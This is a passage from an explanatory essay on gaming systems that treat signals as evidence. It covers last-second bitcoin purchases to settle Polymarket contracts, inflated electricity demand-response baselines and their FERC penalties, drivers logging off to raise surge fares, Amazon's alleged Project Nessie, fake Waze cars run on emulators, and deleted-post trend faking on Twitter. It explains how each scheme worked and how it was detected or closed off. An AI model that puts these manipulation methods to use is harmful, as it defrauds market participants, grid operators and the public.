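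These figures are shares of flash loan thefts, which accounted for only about 18% of the $6.568 billion that attackers took from such programs in the period. Neither the Mango Markets trades nor the Nostra attack used a flash loan, so a fall in price manipulation by flash loan is weak evidence about cases like theirs.

### Bitcoin contracts that settle every five minutes

The most detailed evidence comes from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), which studies a much larger market on Polymarket. One contract pays $1 if the price of bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start, and a matching contract pays if the price is lower. Trading began on 12 February 2026, and a new period starts every five minutes, day and night.

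Until August 2026, each contract settled on two oracle prices, one from the start of the period and one from the end. Several data firms each average prices across many exchanges, each operator of the oracle, Chainlink, takes the median of those averages, and the network publishes the median of the operators' figures. This guards against a false report from one exchange, but much less against real purchases. When someone buys heavily on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, other traders profit from the price gap by buying on cheaper exchanges, which raises prices there within moments. Binance's price was typically within about 0.025% of the oracle's, and the two finished on the same side of the starting price about 85% of the time.

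In a typical five-minute period, people traded about 105,000 of the $1 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance. Moving the larger market to win a bet in the smaller one can still make sense, because the manipulator only has to move the price at the very end, and often not by much, since the median change over five minutes was 0.066%. Moving the price is also cheap, because the manipulator can resell the bitcoin. Someone who buys $300,000 of bitcoin and resells it at an average loss of 0.02% loses $60, plus trading fees.

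In Dai and colleagues' model of this choice, a manipulator buys a contract, other people's trades move the price of bitcoin, and the manipulator can then buy bitcoin just before the contract settles. Buying is profitable only if the price has moved against the contract, because otherwise the contract will probably win anyway. If the manipulator pushes the price too often, market makers, the firms that post prices at which others can trade, come to expect late purchases that reflect no news and raise their prices less in response. For the paper's numerical example, the formulas imply that the manipulator takes part in only about 4% of contracts.

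Ordinary bettors lose in the model even when no manipulator is involved in their contract. The market makers in bitcoin can't tell a manipulator's trade from a genuine late purchase, so they respond less to both. As a result, a contract that costs 50 cents in the example wins only 47% of the time.

### Trading in the last ten seconds

Dai and colleagues divided each five-minute period into 30 intervals of ten seconds and measured trading on Binance in each. They compared the weeks from 12 February to 8 April 2026 with July to early October 2025, before any contracts of this type existed. Their main measure was net order flow, the difference between the amounts that traders bought and sold at other people's posted prices. After the contracts launched, net order flow in the last ten seconds was 50% higher, relative to the rest of the period, than it had been before. The size of price changes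 in those seconds rose by 15%.

About a tenth of the price change in the last ten seconds then tended to reverse over the next ten. Dai and colleagues found no such reversal before the launch. A change caused by news about bitcoin would have lasted longer.

A launch date alone is weak evidence, because other things may have changed in the same months. Comparing contracts within the same weeks gives stronger evidence. In about 6% of periods, Polymarket prices still implied a 40% to 60% chance for each side ten seconds before the end. A small push is most likely to change the outcome in these periods. Their last-second rise in order flow was about 3.9 times as large as in other periods, and about a quarter of the price change reversed, compared with a tenth in the others.

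Dai and colleagues then looked for individual periods that probably contained a push. They divided the net order flow in each period's last ten seconds by its typical level earlier in that period, and labelled the top tenth, 1,613 periods, as manipulated. The ratio in these periods was at least 16. They were more common at weekends and during the Asian and overnight hours, when fewer people trade and a given sum moves the price further.

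The table shows how often the less likely side won, depending on whether a labelled burst of trading favoured it.

| Price of the favourite ten seconds before the end | Less likely side wins, ordinary periods | Less likely side wins after a burst in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

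In the bottom row, the contract on the less likely side cost at most 10 cents and won 34% of the time after such a burst. A manipulator who bought 10,000 of them at 10 cents each could expect to gain $2,400, before subtracting the cost of the push.

The gap between 34% and 1% shows that late trading often overturned outcomes that had looked nearly certain, but not why people traded. A burst of buying for any reason raises the price, so the side that gains from a higher price will win more often. The label is also defined to cover a tenth of all periods, and some of those would have had large bursts without any manipulation. Stronger evidence that the bursts were deliberate is that they were concentrated in undecided periods and that there were quick reversals.

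### The 821 wallets

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five labelled periods and made at least $2,000 from them overall. The 821 wallets that met these criteria, out of about 243,000, together made $8.2 million in the labelled periods and about $90,000 in all the others.

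Polymarket's market makers lost $0.6 million in the labelled periods, and everyone else, mostly small traders, lost $7.6 million. The market makers largely protected themselves by withdrawing their offers as the end approached, especially when the outcome was still open.

The study infers manipulation from these profits and does not observe it directly. The Binance data show the price, size and direction of each trade, but do not link any bitcoin purchase to a Polymarket wallet. A wallet could have qualified through luck, or because its owner was good at predicting when other people would push the price. Several wallets may also belong to one person. The $8.2 million is the total before subtracting Polymarket's fees and any losses on bitcoin trades.

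Part of the result also follows automatically from how Dai and colleagues chose the wallets. Only wallets that had made money in the labelled periods could qualify, so the group's profit in those periods had to be positive. One trader's gain on a contract is another's loss, so the remaining wallets had to lose the same amount. A group that had merely been lucky would also roughly break even in other periods, as this one did. Choosing wallets by their profits in half of the labelled periods and then measuring their profits in the other half would give a better estimate of how much manipulators earned.

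### Whether the trades were hedges

The bursts might come from hedging rather than manipulation. A market maker who has sold many contracts that pay if bitcoin rises can lose money when it does. Buying bitcoin offsets that risk and could push up the price without anyone intending it.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, the market makers' exposure built up steadily through each period, so a hedger should have bought steadily too, but net order flow on Binance was close to zero until late in the period, and most of it came in the final ten seconds. Second, a contract whose outcome is nearly certain hardly changes in value when bitcoin moves a little, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet bursts overturned a third of the outcomes in the bottom row of the table.

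The near-certainty argument is stronger for some of those contracts than for others. If changes in the underlying price follow a normal distribution, a contract priced at 99 cents is about 7% as sensitive to that price as one priced at 50 cents, but a contract priced at 90 cents is still 44% as sensitive. The timing of the trades is harder to explain as hedging, although a market maker could choose to wait until the end to hedge.

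### Longer periods and averaged prices

Polymarket also offers a fifteen-minute bitcoin contract, which started in October 2025 and used the same settlement rule. It was the most heavily traded contract of this type until the five-minute contract arrived. Dai and colleagues found that it raised order flow in the last ten seconds by only about 7%, with no measurable effect on the size of price changes and no reversal.

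Their model predicts a weaker effect over 15 minutes than over five because bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price, so a push of a given size decides the outcome less often. A simple calculation suggests this may not be the whole explanation. If price changes are random, the typical distance from the starting price after 15 minutes is about 1.7 times the distance after five, which makes close finishes only about 40% rarer.

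A second change came in August 2026. Dai and colleagues had posted the first version of their paper on 30 June, Bloomberg had reported on it on 15 July, and Polymarket had announced a new settlement rule on 30 July. From 7 August, the five-minute contract settled on a time-weighted average price over 30 seconds, extended to 60 seconds from 14 August. A push confined to the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price a sixth as much as it did before.

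Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with the 79 days from 14 August. Before the switch, last-second order flow was 30% higher than it had been before any of these contracts existed. Afterwards it was 13% higher, and price changes in those seconds were no longer unusually large. The increase before the switch was still more than three times as large in undecided periods as in the others, but they found no difference afterwards.

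Large bursts of trading still occurred, but they no longer decided the contracts. When the favourite's price was at least 90 cents, the less likely side had won 27% of the time after a burst in its favour in the 79 days before the switch. That fell to 2.5%, close to the 2% in ordinary periods. (For the later contracts, Dai and colleagues used the favourite's price 60 seconds before the end, when the averaging began.)

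The same rule for identifying manipulators, applied to the 79 days before the switch, picked out 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in labelled periods. In the 79 days after the switch, those wallets made $8,000 in such periods, or about $6 per period, compared with $3,168 before. Only 323 of them were still trading the contract.

A group chosen for its past winnings would probably have done worse in the next 79 days under any rule, so the large fall in profits is weaker evidence than the changes in order flow and outcomes. Those changes don't depend on which wallets the researchers chose. Publicity may also have deterred some manipulators. Switching to averaging reduces the need for last-second hedging, so the effects of the switch do not rule out hedging as a cause of the earlier bursts. Late bursts did stop overturning results once the contract no longer depended on a single price.

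The switch to the new rule also helps estimate how many labelled periods involved no manipulation. Before the switch, 10.3% of periods met the threshold, and 6.2% met the same threshold afterwards. If few of the later bursts were manipulation, ordinary trading could account for more than half of the earlier ones.

Manipulators could have responded by spreading their purchases over the full 60 seconds. Dai and colleagues found that some trading moved earlier, but this shift was not concentrated in undecided periods. They also found that no more money than usual moved between traders in the periods with the most one-sided trading.

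### The US rule on manipulable contracts

US law requires contracts on registered exchanges to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees these exchanges, reaffirmed in 2026 that the rule covers contracts on events. Dai and colleagues argue that contracts on asset prices raise exactly the problem the rule is meant to prevent. But the rule does not apply to every market. The Paris temperature bets took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which NPR describes as unregulated and which Americans can use only by disguising their location.

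Similar contracts are spreading to other assets. In August 2026 Kalshi, a US exchange regulated by the CFTC, introduced fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver. Some other exchanges already avoid settling on one instant's price. CME Group, a large futures exchange, settles its hourly contracts on the volume-weighted average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on the Nasdaq-100 index run for at least a week and settle on prices from the exchange's closing auction, which combines many traders' orders.

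## Changing real behaviour to shift a baseline or a price

Some manipulators change their real behaviour and leave the readings accurate, as a driver does by crawling along a street. A factory can buy more electricity for a week, a buyer can turn down a good offer, and drivers can go offline. The system goes wrong because it treats this behaviour as evidence of what they would normally do.

### Paying a factory to use less electricity

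In demand response programs, grid operators pay large customers to use less electricity when it is expensive. The right payment depends on something nobody can measure, which is how much the customer would have used without the program. Operators therefore estimate it with a baseline computed from the customer's own meter readings:

payment = price × (baseline − actual use).

A customer can earn more by using less, which is what the operator wants, or by raising the baseline.

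FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes how a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, raised its baseline. FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees US wholesale electricity markets. The mill used about 95 megawatts (MW) of electricity and produced most of it with its own generator. In 2007 the consultancy Competitive Energy Services (CES) and its managing member, Richard Silkman, suggested that the mill join a program run by ISO New England, the regional grid operator. A new participant's baseline for each hour of the day was its average grid purchase in that hour over its first five business days.

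Those days were 24 to 27 July and 30 July 2007. Shortly before the program's hours began at 7 a.m. each day, the mill turned its generator down and bought the missing electricity from the grid. Its purchases rose from about 5–10 MW to 30–45 MW and stayed there until 6 p.m. The mill's total use of electricity did not need to change. It could have generated the extra power more cheaply than it bought it, and it expected the five days to cost about $120,000.

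On 31 July the mill ran its generator as usual, and ISO New England paid $36,193 for the apparent reduction. The mill's share of the payment was 85%, so about four such days would cover the cost.

### How the baseline froze

After the first five days, ISO New England updated the baseline daily with a weighted average of the previous baseline and the new meter readings. These updates would normally have corrected the error. With a weight of 0.1 on each new day, for example, an excess of 30 MW would shrink to about 10 MW after ten ordinary days.

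But the operator left out of the baseline any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut consumption, because a customer who really cuts back uses less than normal, and counting that day would unfairly lower the baseline. The recency weight α was in effect zero on excluded days.

Silkman told the mill that its baseline would stay the same if ISO New England accepted an offer every day. From 31 July until early February 2008, CES and the mill submitted offers on almost every working day, nearly always at the lowest price the program allowed, $50 per megawatt-hour. The market price was usually higher, so ISO New England accepted the offers and the baseline hardly moved.

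The usual limit on the total error from a push did not apply here, because the mill could choose which days counted. Five unusual days raised the payments it received for six months. ISO New England paid out $3.34 million, of which the mill received $2.84 million, almost 24 times the expected cost. CES received about $167,000. Most of the rest went to Constellation, the energy company that had enrolled the mill.

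In January 2008 ISO New England told market participants that several customers had learned to profit from inflated baselines. The next month it raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121. At that price many offers would fail, and the days when they failed would again count towards the baseline.

### The dispute over fraud

CES and Silkman did not dispute the main facts, but they denied fraud. They argued that the mill's grid purchases varied from hour to hour, so there was no obvious normal level, and that no rule told customers how to run their generators during the baseline days. They blamed the program's fixed minimum price. They also said ISO New England and Constellation had the mill's meter data and so could not have been deceived. When the generator broke down in November 2007, ISO New England had even told CES to restore the July baseline.

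FERC replied that the mill had bought expensive power in exactly the hours that set the baseline, and that this served no legitimate purpose. The operator had the readings but did not know why the purchases had risen, so its advice in November was not approval. FERC's enforcement staff accepted that repeated offers at the minimum price would not have been manipulation on their own.

The definition of fraud mattered because the meter readings were accurate. FERC's definition covers false statements and also any action intended to impair a well-functioning market. It is broader than the wire fraud charge in the Mango Markets case, which depended on a false statement. FERC also found that CES had made a false statement by registering the mill as able to reduce its load by 20 MW.

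The mill settled first, agreeing under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) to pay a $10 million penalty and return its $2.84 million. Because the mill was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million for both, leaving an effective penalty of $200,000. The mill admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violation. Its managers had repeatedly asked CES whether the plan was legitimate, and CES and Silkman had assured them that it was.

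In August 2013 FERC ordered CES to pay $7.5 million and return its share of the payments. A separate *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) fined Silkman $1.25 million. Their spokesman told the Press Herald that they had not yet received a fair hearing or a chance to cross-examine witnesses. FERC went to federal court that December to enforce the penalties, and in January 2019 the U.S. District Court (2019) rejected the argument that FERC had acted too late.

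The case ended in a settlement 13 years after the five days in July. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* lists penalties of $708,159 for CES and $600,000 for Silkman, together about 15% of the original fines. CES also returned $166,841.

### A week of waste in Indiana

The gap remained elsewhere after it was closed in New England. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, also left out days with accepted offers when it calculated baselines from certain days in the previous 45.

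Linde, an industrial gas company, has a plant in Indiana that separates oxygen, nitrogen and argon from air and can use 330 MW. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), Linde worked out that seven days of high consumption would set its baseline for the next 38 days. It kept consumption high for about a week without making offers. For about the next six weeks it ran the plant at the lower level it had already planned, and MISO paid it for the difference between the baseline and its actual consumption.

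One extra megawatt of consumption throughout the seven days raises the baseline by a megawatt for 38 days. If the payment for each megawatt-hour equals the cost of using one, the scheme earns 38/7, or about 5.4, times what it costs. At that ratio, electricity is worth buying even if the buyer has no use for it, so from 2020 Linde ran some equipment only to raise its consumption and released the resulting gases into the air.

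Linde and the local utility through which it took part agreed to return $56.2 million, and Linde paid a further $10.5 million penalty. Neither company admitted or denied a violation. FERC's staff concluded that Linde had broken MISO's rules by not changing its consumption when MISO accepted its offers, and they did not rely on fraud to reach that conclusion.

Big River Steel, a mill in Arkansas, raised the payments it received without wasting any electricity. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2023) explains that MISO normally based the mill's baseline on its five highest-consumption days among those without accepted offers. From 2019, the mill offered a reduction of just 1 MW every day, so every day had an accepted offer. In that situation, the rule used the five highest-consumption days of all 45. Because the mill's consumption rose and fell with its furnaces, an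 average day looked like a reduction compared with those five.

A 2016 presentation by MISO's staff had given Big River some reason to think that it could be paid for outages it had planned anyway. FERC took the presentation into account when it set the penalty. The mill and its utility returned about $21 million, and the mill paid a $6 million penalty, again without admitting or denying a violation.

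The *2024 State of the Market Report* (2025) by Potomac Economics, which monitors MISO's markets, attributes the vast majority of payments in this part of the program in 2021 and 2022 to two strategies: inflating baselines and collecting money for reductions that would have happened anyway. After the two main participants stopped, total payments fell to $3.2 million in 2023.

### MISO's 2025 rules

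MISO's new rules took effect on 19 July 2025. The Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Electricity Committee* (2025) describes several changes aimed at baselines:

- When a customer has few days without accepted offers, MISO uses a lower average than before. This addresses the advantage that Big River gained from its daily 1 MW offers.
- Customers must offer reductions at a minimum price of about $40 per MWh, and they can no longer schedule themselves regardless of price. Both changes make it harder to have an offer accepted every day.
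- Customers must take action to reduce their load or increase their own generation, and must attest that the reduction was not already planned.

The minimum price is probably the weakest of these. Patton (2025), in *IMM Quarterly Report*, gives an average MISO energy price of $48.56 per MWh for summer 2025. A few expensive hours can raise such an average, so a $40 offer would still fail to clear in many hours. But the Rumford mill kept its baseline frozen with $50 offers, and New England's remedy was a $121 minimum.

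With the attestation, a company can still plan a week of high consumption, but it must now also make a false statement. That should make cases easier to prove.

There is little evidence so far on how well the rules work. Patton reports that demand response performed well in summer 2025, but says the improvement began eight months before the new rules, in November 2024, when MISO stopped accepting a category of customers whose consumption comes in batches.

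Stricter rules can also burden honest providers. In 2026 FERC accepted further changes to how MISO credits and tests these customers, though one commissioner dissented. Another commissioner concurred but warned, in FERC's *Docket Nos. ER25-1886-000, ER25-1886-001*, that some of the changes could make access to the market significantly more burdensome for honest providers, such as those with their own generators. The concurring commissioner wanted more demand response, which met only 6.5% of peak demand in the organised US markets.

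### Buyers who refuse good offers

A buyer can mislead a seller in a similar way if the seller uses the buyer's own purchases to learn what to charge. Shoppers do this across many firms when they buy less to protect their consumer scores. In the simplest case, one buyer deals repeatedly with one seller.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies buyers who change their behaviour to shift a price. Its motivating case is online advertising, where an advertiser may buy from the same exchange thousands of times. In each round the seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. Only the buyer knows what the advertising slot is worth.

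Suppose each slot is worth 80 cents to the buyer, and the seller searches for that value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The first price is 50 cents. If the buyer accepts, the seller concludes that the value is between 50 cents and $1, and asks for 75 cents next. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that the value is below 50 cents and never asks for that much again.

Refusing costs the buyer 30 cents now but leaves at least 30 cents of profit on every later slot. Accepting brings 30 cents now, 5 cents in the next round and very little after that, so any reasonably patient buyer should refuse. Halving finds the value quickly when buyers consider only the current price, but a patient buyer can make the seller's estimate far too low.

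For a buyer whose value stays the same, Amin and colleagues propose a slower search. The seller starts high, cuts the price by a small fraction d after each refusal, and never raises it. Refusing then gains the buyer much less. Let v be the buyer's value, p the current price, and β the value to the buyer of a dollar one round later. A refusal gives up v − p now and saves dp in each later round, which is worth dpβ/(1 − β) in total. The buyer therefore starts accepting once the price falls to

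p = v/(1 + dβ/(1 − β)).

A small d brings this price close to v, but the seller then sells nothing for many rounds while the price falls. Setting d near 1/√(HT) is a good compromise over T rounds, where H = 1/(1 − β) measures the buyer's patience. The seller's loss then grows roughly in proportion to √(HT). The table applies this to 10,000 slots worth 80 cents each, with a starting price of $1.

| β | H | First price the buyer accepts | Revenue lost, compared with charging 80 cents throughout |
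|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 78 cents | 4% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 73 cents | 12% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 61 cents | 36% |

No pricing rule removes the problem. Amin and colleagues prove that the seller's unavoidable loss increases with the buyer's patience. If the buyer values later rounds as much as the current one, the loss is proportional to the number of rounds, so a longer relationship does not help the seller learn.

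The seller has an advantage only if it is more patient than the buyer. This is plausible when the buyer is an advertiser whose campaign ends on Friday, but less so when the buyer is a large company that buys slots all year. The seller must also keep to its announced rule, because a buyer who expects the price to rise after the first purchase has a reason to keep refusing.

The problem is smaller when many buyers face the same price. A buyer who refuses then bears the whole loss from missing a slot but shares the benefit of a lower price with everyone else. A group of buyers could get around this by agreeing to refuse together.

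### Drivers who log off together

In May 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were raising fares by agreeing to switch off their apps at the same time, a few minutes before planes landed. Drivers said the resulting surcharge reached $10 or $12, and sometimes more, before they went back online. They complained to the station about low pay. Uber said the practice was neither widespread nor permitted, and that it had technical safeguards against it.

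Unlike phantom phones, these drivers existed and were really unavailable while they were offline. The app was wrong only about why.

*Anomalous Supply Shortages from Dynamic Pricing in On-Demand Mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) analyses drivers' incentive to log off. In its model, drivers choose whether to be online, and the surcharge rises as the number of available drivers falls relative to demand. Whether logging off pays depends on how many passengers there are and how easily higher fares deter them.

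Suppose ten drivers are waiting for ten passengers at the normal fare of $20, so together they would earn $200. If they log off until the fare reaches $30, they earn more as long as at least seven passengers still want a ride. Business travellers who have just landed may well pay the higher fare. If only six passengers do, the drivers earn $180, which is $20 less than if they had stayed online.

The agreement is also less likely to hold when drivers outnumber willing passengers. With 20 drivers and ten passengers, half the drivers will get no fare, so each is tempted to log on before the others. If there are at least as many passengers as drivers, every driver who waits will get a fare and has little reason to return early.

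Schröder and colleagues also collected fare estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas. For trips from Reagan airport, they found repeated short spikes in the surcharge, unlike the slower changes they would expect from ordinary swings in demand. Some other routes showed a similar pattern. The spikes at Reagan are consistent with the drivers' account, but the data cover fares, not which drivers were online, and a plane full of passengers can also cause a short spike. The strongest evidence for coordination at Reagan is still that drivers described it to a reporter.

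If an app based the surcharge on the average number of drivers over the past 30 minutes, a three-minute log-off by every driver would lower the average by only a tenth. But the app would also be slow to attract drivers in a real shortage.

### Raising prices where rivals will follow

Many online retailers use programs that check Amazon's prices and match them. In a lawsuit filed with 17 states in September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon exploited these live feeds for profit. The FTC says that an Amazon algorithm called Project Nessie predicted which products' prices rivals would raise if Amazon did so first, and that Amazon then raised its prices on those products and kept them there after rivals followed.

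The prices were genuine, and customers paid them. The FTC objects to the effect on the rivals' pricing programs, which treated increases intended to make rivals raise their own prices as ordinary market prices.

Such a test can be cheap. Suppose a shop sells 100 units of a product a day at a profit of $5 each, and raises the price by $1. If rivals follow and it still sells 95, its daily profit rises from $500 to $570. If they don't and it sells only 60, its profit falls to $360, but it can reverse the increase the next day. Two days at the higher profit make up for one failed day, and a successful increase can last for months. A shop that can predict which rivals will follow will fail less often.

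The FTC says the project earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. According to the complaint, in April 2018 alone the project set prices for more than eight million items that customers bought, which together cost almost $194 million. The FTC also alleges that Amazon switched the algorithm off during Prime Day sales and the holiday season, when it expected more attention from the media and shoppers. Amazon stopped using the algorithm in 2019, but the complaint says a senior executive later suggested bringing it back.

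Amazon says the FTC grossly mischaracterises the project. It says the project was meant to stop automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it tried the tool on a subset of products for a few years, then scrapped it because it did not work as intended.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Two programs that always undercut each other can push a price below cost. A tool that raises the price and waits for the rival to follow would stop this, but it could also raise a price that was already profitable. The products' margins before and after the increases, and Amazon's internal measure of success, would help distinguish the two uses.

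Amazon's pricing also raises a legal question that the electricity cases did not. The Rumford mill promised to cut its consumption without intending to, whereas a shop does not owe its competitors a low price. The FTC therefore brought the Nessie claim under its power to prohibit unfair methods of competition, separately from its claims that Amazon illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2024 Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's claims, including this one, to proceed, and the court later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

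## Faking volume with phantom devices, deleted posts and cancelled orders

Many systems treat quantity as evidence. A navigation app infers a traffic jam from many slow-moving phones, a social network infers public interest from many posts on a subject, and traders infer demand from many orders to buy. But someone can produce the quantity without the traffic, interest or demand it normally indicates. A phone doesn't have to be in a car, one person can run a thousand accounts, and a trader can cancel an order before anyone accepts it.

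Faking volume is usually cheaper than changing real behaviour. The Rumford mill had to buy expensive electricity for five days to raise its baseline, and drivers who log off together give up fares while they wait. A fake post costs almost nothing to send, and its sender can delete it before anyone complains. If each fake signal costs c, including the expected penalty, and it takes n of them to change the system's decision, the manipulation is profitable when the gain exceeds nc. Being able to withdraw a signal lowers c, because the sender avoids the obligations and evidence it would otherwise create. The number n can also be small when few genuine signals arrive at the same place and time.

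### A handcart on an empty street

In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert showed how he had pulled a handcart of 99 second-hand smartphones through the city. According to the Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks*, the cart could turn a street on Google Maps from green to red and so divert drivers. Weckert confirmed in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) that the map really had shown a traffic jam.

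The phones could report accurate data because they really were in the street, moving at walking pace. The mistake was to count them as 99 slow vehicles instead of one observation repeated 99 times.

Using real phones made the stunt a lot of work. My Modern Met's *Artist Creates Virtual Traffic Jam on Google Maps* describes almost a year of preparation, in which Weckert collected cheap phones and persuaded friends to lend him theirs. His performance was not a controlled test, so it doesn't show how few phones would have been enough.

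### Fake cars in Waze

Researchers had already measured this for Waze, a navigation app that Google bought in 2013. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, ran the app on emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone, and fed it invented GPS positions. ("Sybil" is the computer-science term for a fake identity.)

On an empty road, one fake car could make Waze show a jam if the car's speed fell below 40 mph on a highway, 20 mph on a local road or 15 mph on a residential street. The researchers got the same result on 18 other roads in five US states and British Columbia. The jam stayed on the map for 25 to 30 minutes if no other car came past. Waze rerouted drivers automatically whenever a detour looked faster than the road with the fake jam.

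The attacker could also file false reports of accidents and road closures, which stayed on the map for about 30 minutes. Two users in a row could remove a report by marking it "not there", but the attacker could prevent this by having another fake car thank the first for its report. Google Maps also showed these false events without checking them, but it did not show the fake jams.

A laptop could run only ten emulators at once, so Wang and colleagues worked out how the app communicated with Waze's server and wrote a small program that sent the same messages. A single server could then run 1,000 fake cars using 2% of its processing power, and one script could register 1,000 accounts in a day. In the largest test, 1,000 fake cars drove along a remote Texas highway at 15 mph for an hour. The jam appeared after five minutes and lasted until the end, even though all the cars used the same internet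 address.

To avoid misleading real drivers, the researchers worked mostly in the early hours, on roads with no Waze users for miles around, and stopped if anyone came near. This kept them from testing fake cars against real ones, so they sent two groups of fake cars, one slow and one fast, past the same point and recorded the speed Waze displayed.

### Why the local share matters

From these tests, Wang and colleagues inferred a formula for how Waze combined the two groups:

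displayed speed = (S_major × N_major + S_avg × N_minor) / (N_major + N_minor).

N_major and N_minor are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, S_major is the larger group's speed, and S_avg is the mean speed of all cars. If the larger group makes up a share p of the cars, the formula gives its speed a weight of p(2 − p) and the smaller group's speed a weight of (1 − p)². A 20% minority therefore has a weight of only 4%, while a bare majority has a weight of about 75%.

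Suppose someone runs 20 fake phones on a service with a million users. They make up 0.002% of the total, and reporting low speeds from all of them would change the average speed of all users by less than a thousandth of a mile per hour. They can have a much larger effect on the estimate for a single street, which depends only on the phones in that street. The table assumes a local road with 15 real drivers travelling at 40 mph and fake phones reporting 5 mph.

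| Fake phones | Mean speed | Median speed | Speed by the inferred Waze formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 mph | 40 mph | 40 mph |
| 10 | 26 mph | 40 mph | 34 mph |
| 14 | 23 mph | 40 mph | 32 mph |
| 16 | 22 mph | 5 mph | 13 mph |
| 20 | 20 mph | 5 mph | 11 mph |

The median, the middle reading when all are in order, is unaffected by the fake phones until they outnumber the real ones, after which it depends only on the fakes. With 20 fakes, it is much further from the true speed than the mean is. The result of the Waze formula changes less abruptly, but it also crosses the 20 mph threshold for a jam when the fakes become the majority.

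No formula that uses only these 35 speeds can solve the problem, because the same readings could come from 20 real drivers stuck in a jam and 15 fake phones reporting high speeds to make the road look clear. To tell the two situations apart, the service needs other information, such as the road's history or evidence that the phones belong to different drivers.

Google relies more on historical patterns where there are few live signals, which gives some protection on quiet roads. But fake phones also add live signals. Unless the service filters them out first, they could lower the estimated speed and also lead the service to give live data more weight.

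### Making a fake car cost as much as a phone

The obvious ways to block fake cars are easy to get around. If a service asks new users to confirm a phone number, attackers can rent disposable numbers. If it accepts only connections from mobile networks, they can connect through a mobile data plan. Ignoring all contradictory reports would be worse, because attackers could then disable the service just by contradicting real drivers.

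Wang and colleagues instead propose that phones occasionally prove they have been near each other. Waze's server would give one phone a random code to broadcast as the name of a short-range Wi-Fi network. A second phone could return the code to the server only if it was close enough to the first to receive it. In tests between two cars travelling at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were within 80 metres of each other and less than 10% beyond 140 metres.

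Each successful exchange creates a link between two accounts. Fake cars can link to each other freely, but they connect to real drivers only through real phones that the attacker drives around. An existing algorithm, SybilRank, can use this difference. It calculates where short random walks along the links would end if they started from a few trusted points, such as the Wi-Fi networks of known hotels. Few walks would reach the fake cars, so those accounts get low trust scores.

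The researchers simulated a network of 10,000 real users and 1,000 fakes. When a single phone connected the fakes to real users, the algorithm ranked a random fake below a random real user more than 98% of the time, even if the phone made 50,000 links. An attacker needed at least 500 phones to make the ranking no better than guessing. To keep 3,000 fakes fairly well hidden, with the ranking right less than 75% of the time, the attacker needed 60,000 meetings with real users, or 120 for each of 500 phones.

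These results depend on a simulated pattern of meetings, and they are less reassuring for small groups. With 20 fakes, the ranking was right 90% of the time, which means that on average about 1,000 of the 10,000 real users would look more suspicious than a given fake. A service that blocked accounts by rank would have to block many real drivers to catch the 20 phones in the example above.

The defence would probably not have stopped Weckert either, because his phones were real and could have exchanged codes with passing cars. It raises the cost of a fake car to about the cost of a phone and someone to carry it. That expense is a serious obstacle to faking traffic across a city, but a much smaller one on a single quiet street.

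Wang and colleagues reported their findings to Waze. An update in April 2016 made the app send a user's location only while the user was driving. This reduced a separate danger they had found, that fake cars could follow real users. The update did not require proof that the app was running on a real phone, and the researchers still regarded fake devices as an unsolved problem.

### Posts deleted before the trend appeared

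Social networks face the same problem when they list popular subjects. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) studied Twitter's list of trends, which Twitter updated every five minutes from recent posts. ("Astroturfing" means faking a grassroots campaign.) When calculating trends, Twitter counted posts that users had already deleted.

In Turkey, sellers of fake trends took advantage of this. They had hundreds of accounts each post the same keyword once, at almost the same moment, and then deleted the posts, usually within ten minutes. To get past the spam filter, a program added random dictionary words, producing posts such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". In 71% of the cases where the researchers could check the timing, every fake post in their sample had been deleted before the keyword reached the trends list.

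Deleting the posts helped the sellers in three ways. Other users couldn't report them as spam. The customer's own posts came first when people clicked on the trend, because there was nothing else to see. And the sellers could use stolen accounts without the owners noticing. To investigate this, the researchers signed up their own account for a free-followers scheme that collected passwords. Over six months, someone used the account to post and delete 563 messages.

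To find deleted posts, Elmas and colleagues used the Internet Archive's random sample of 1% of all tweets, which also included notices of when users deleted them. They first labelled several thousand trends by hand, then built a simple automatic rule. It classed a trend as fake if the sample contained at least four deleted posts made of random words and if more than 45% of all such posts on the trend had been deleted. On later trends kept aside for testing, the rule found 98.9% of the fakes and flagged no genuine trends.

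Four posts in a 1% sample imply about 400 in total. An attack of that size involved around 400 accounts, or 0.003% of Twitter's 11.8 million active users in Turkey. As with the phones, this small share was enough because few people post the same new phrase within the same few minutes. Keywords used in the attacks typically reached the trends list about five minutes after the posts, compared with 63 minutes for other trends.

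### How many trends were fake

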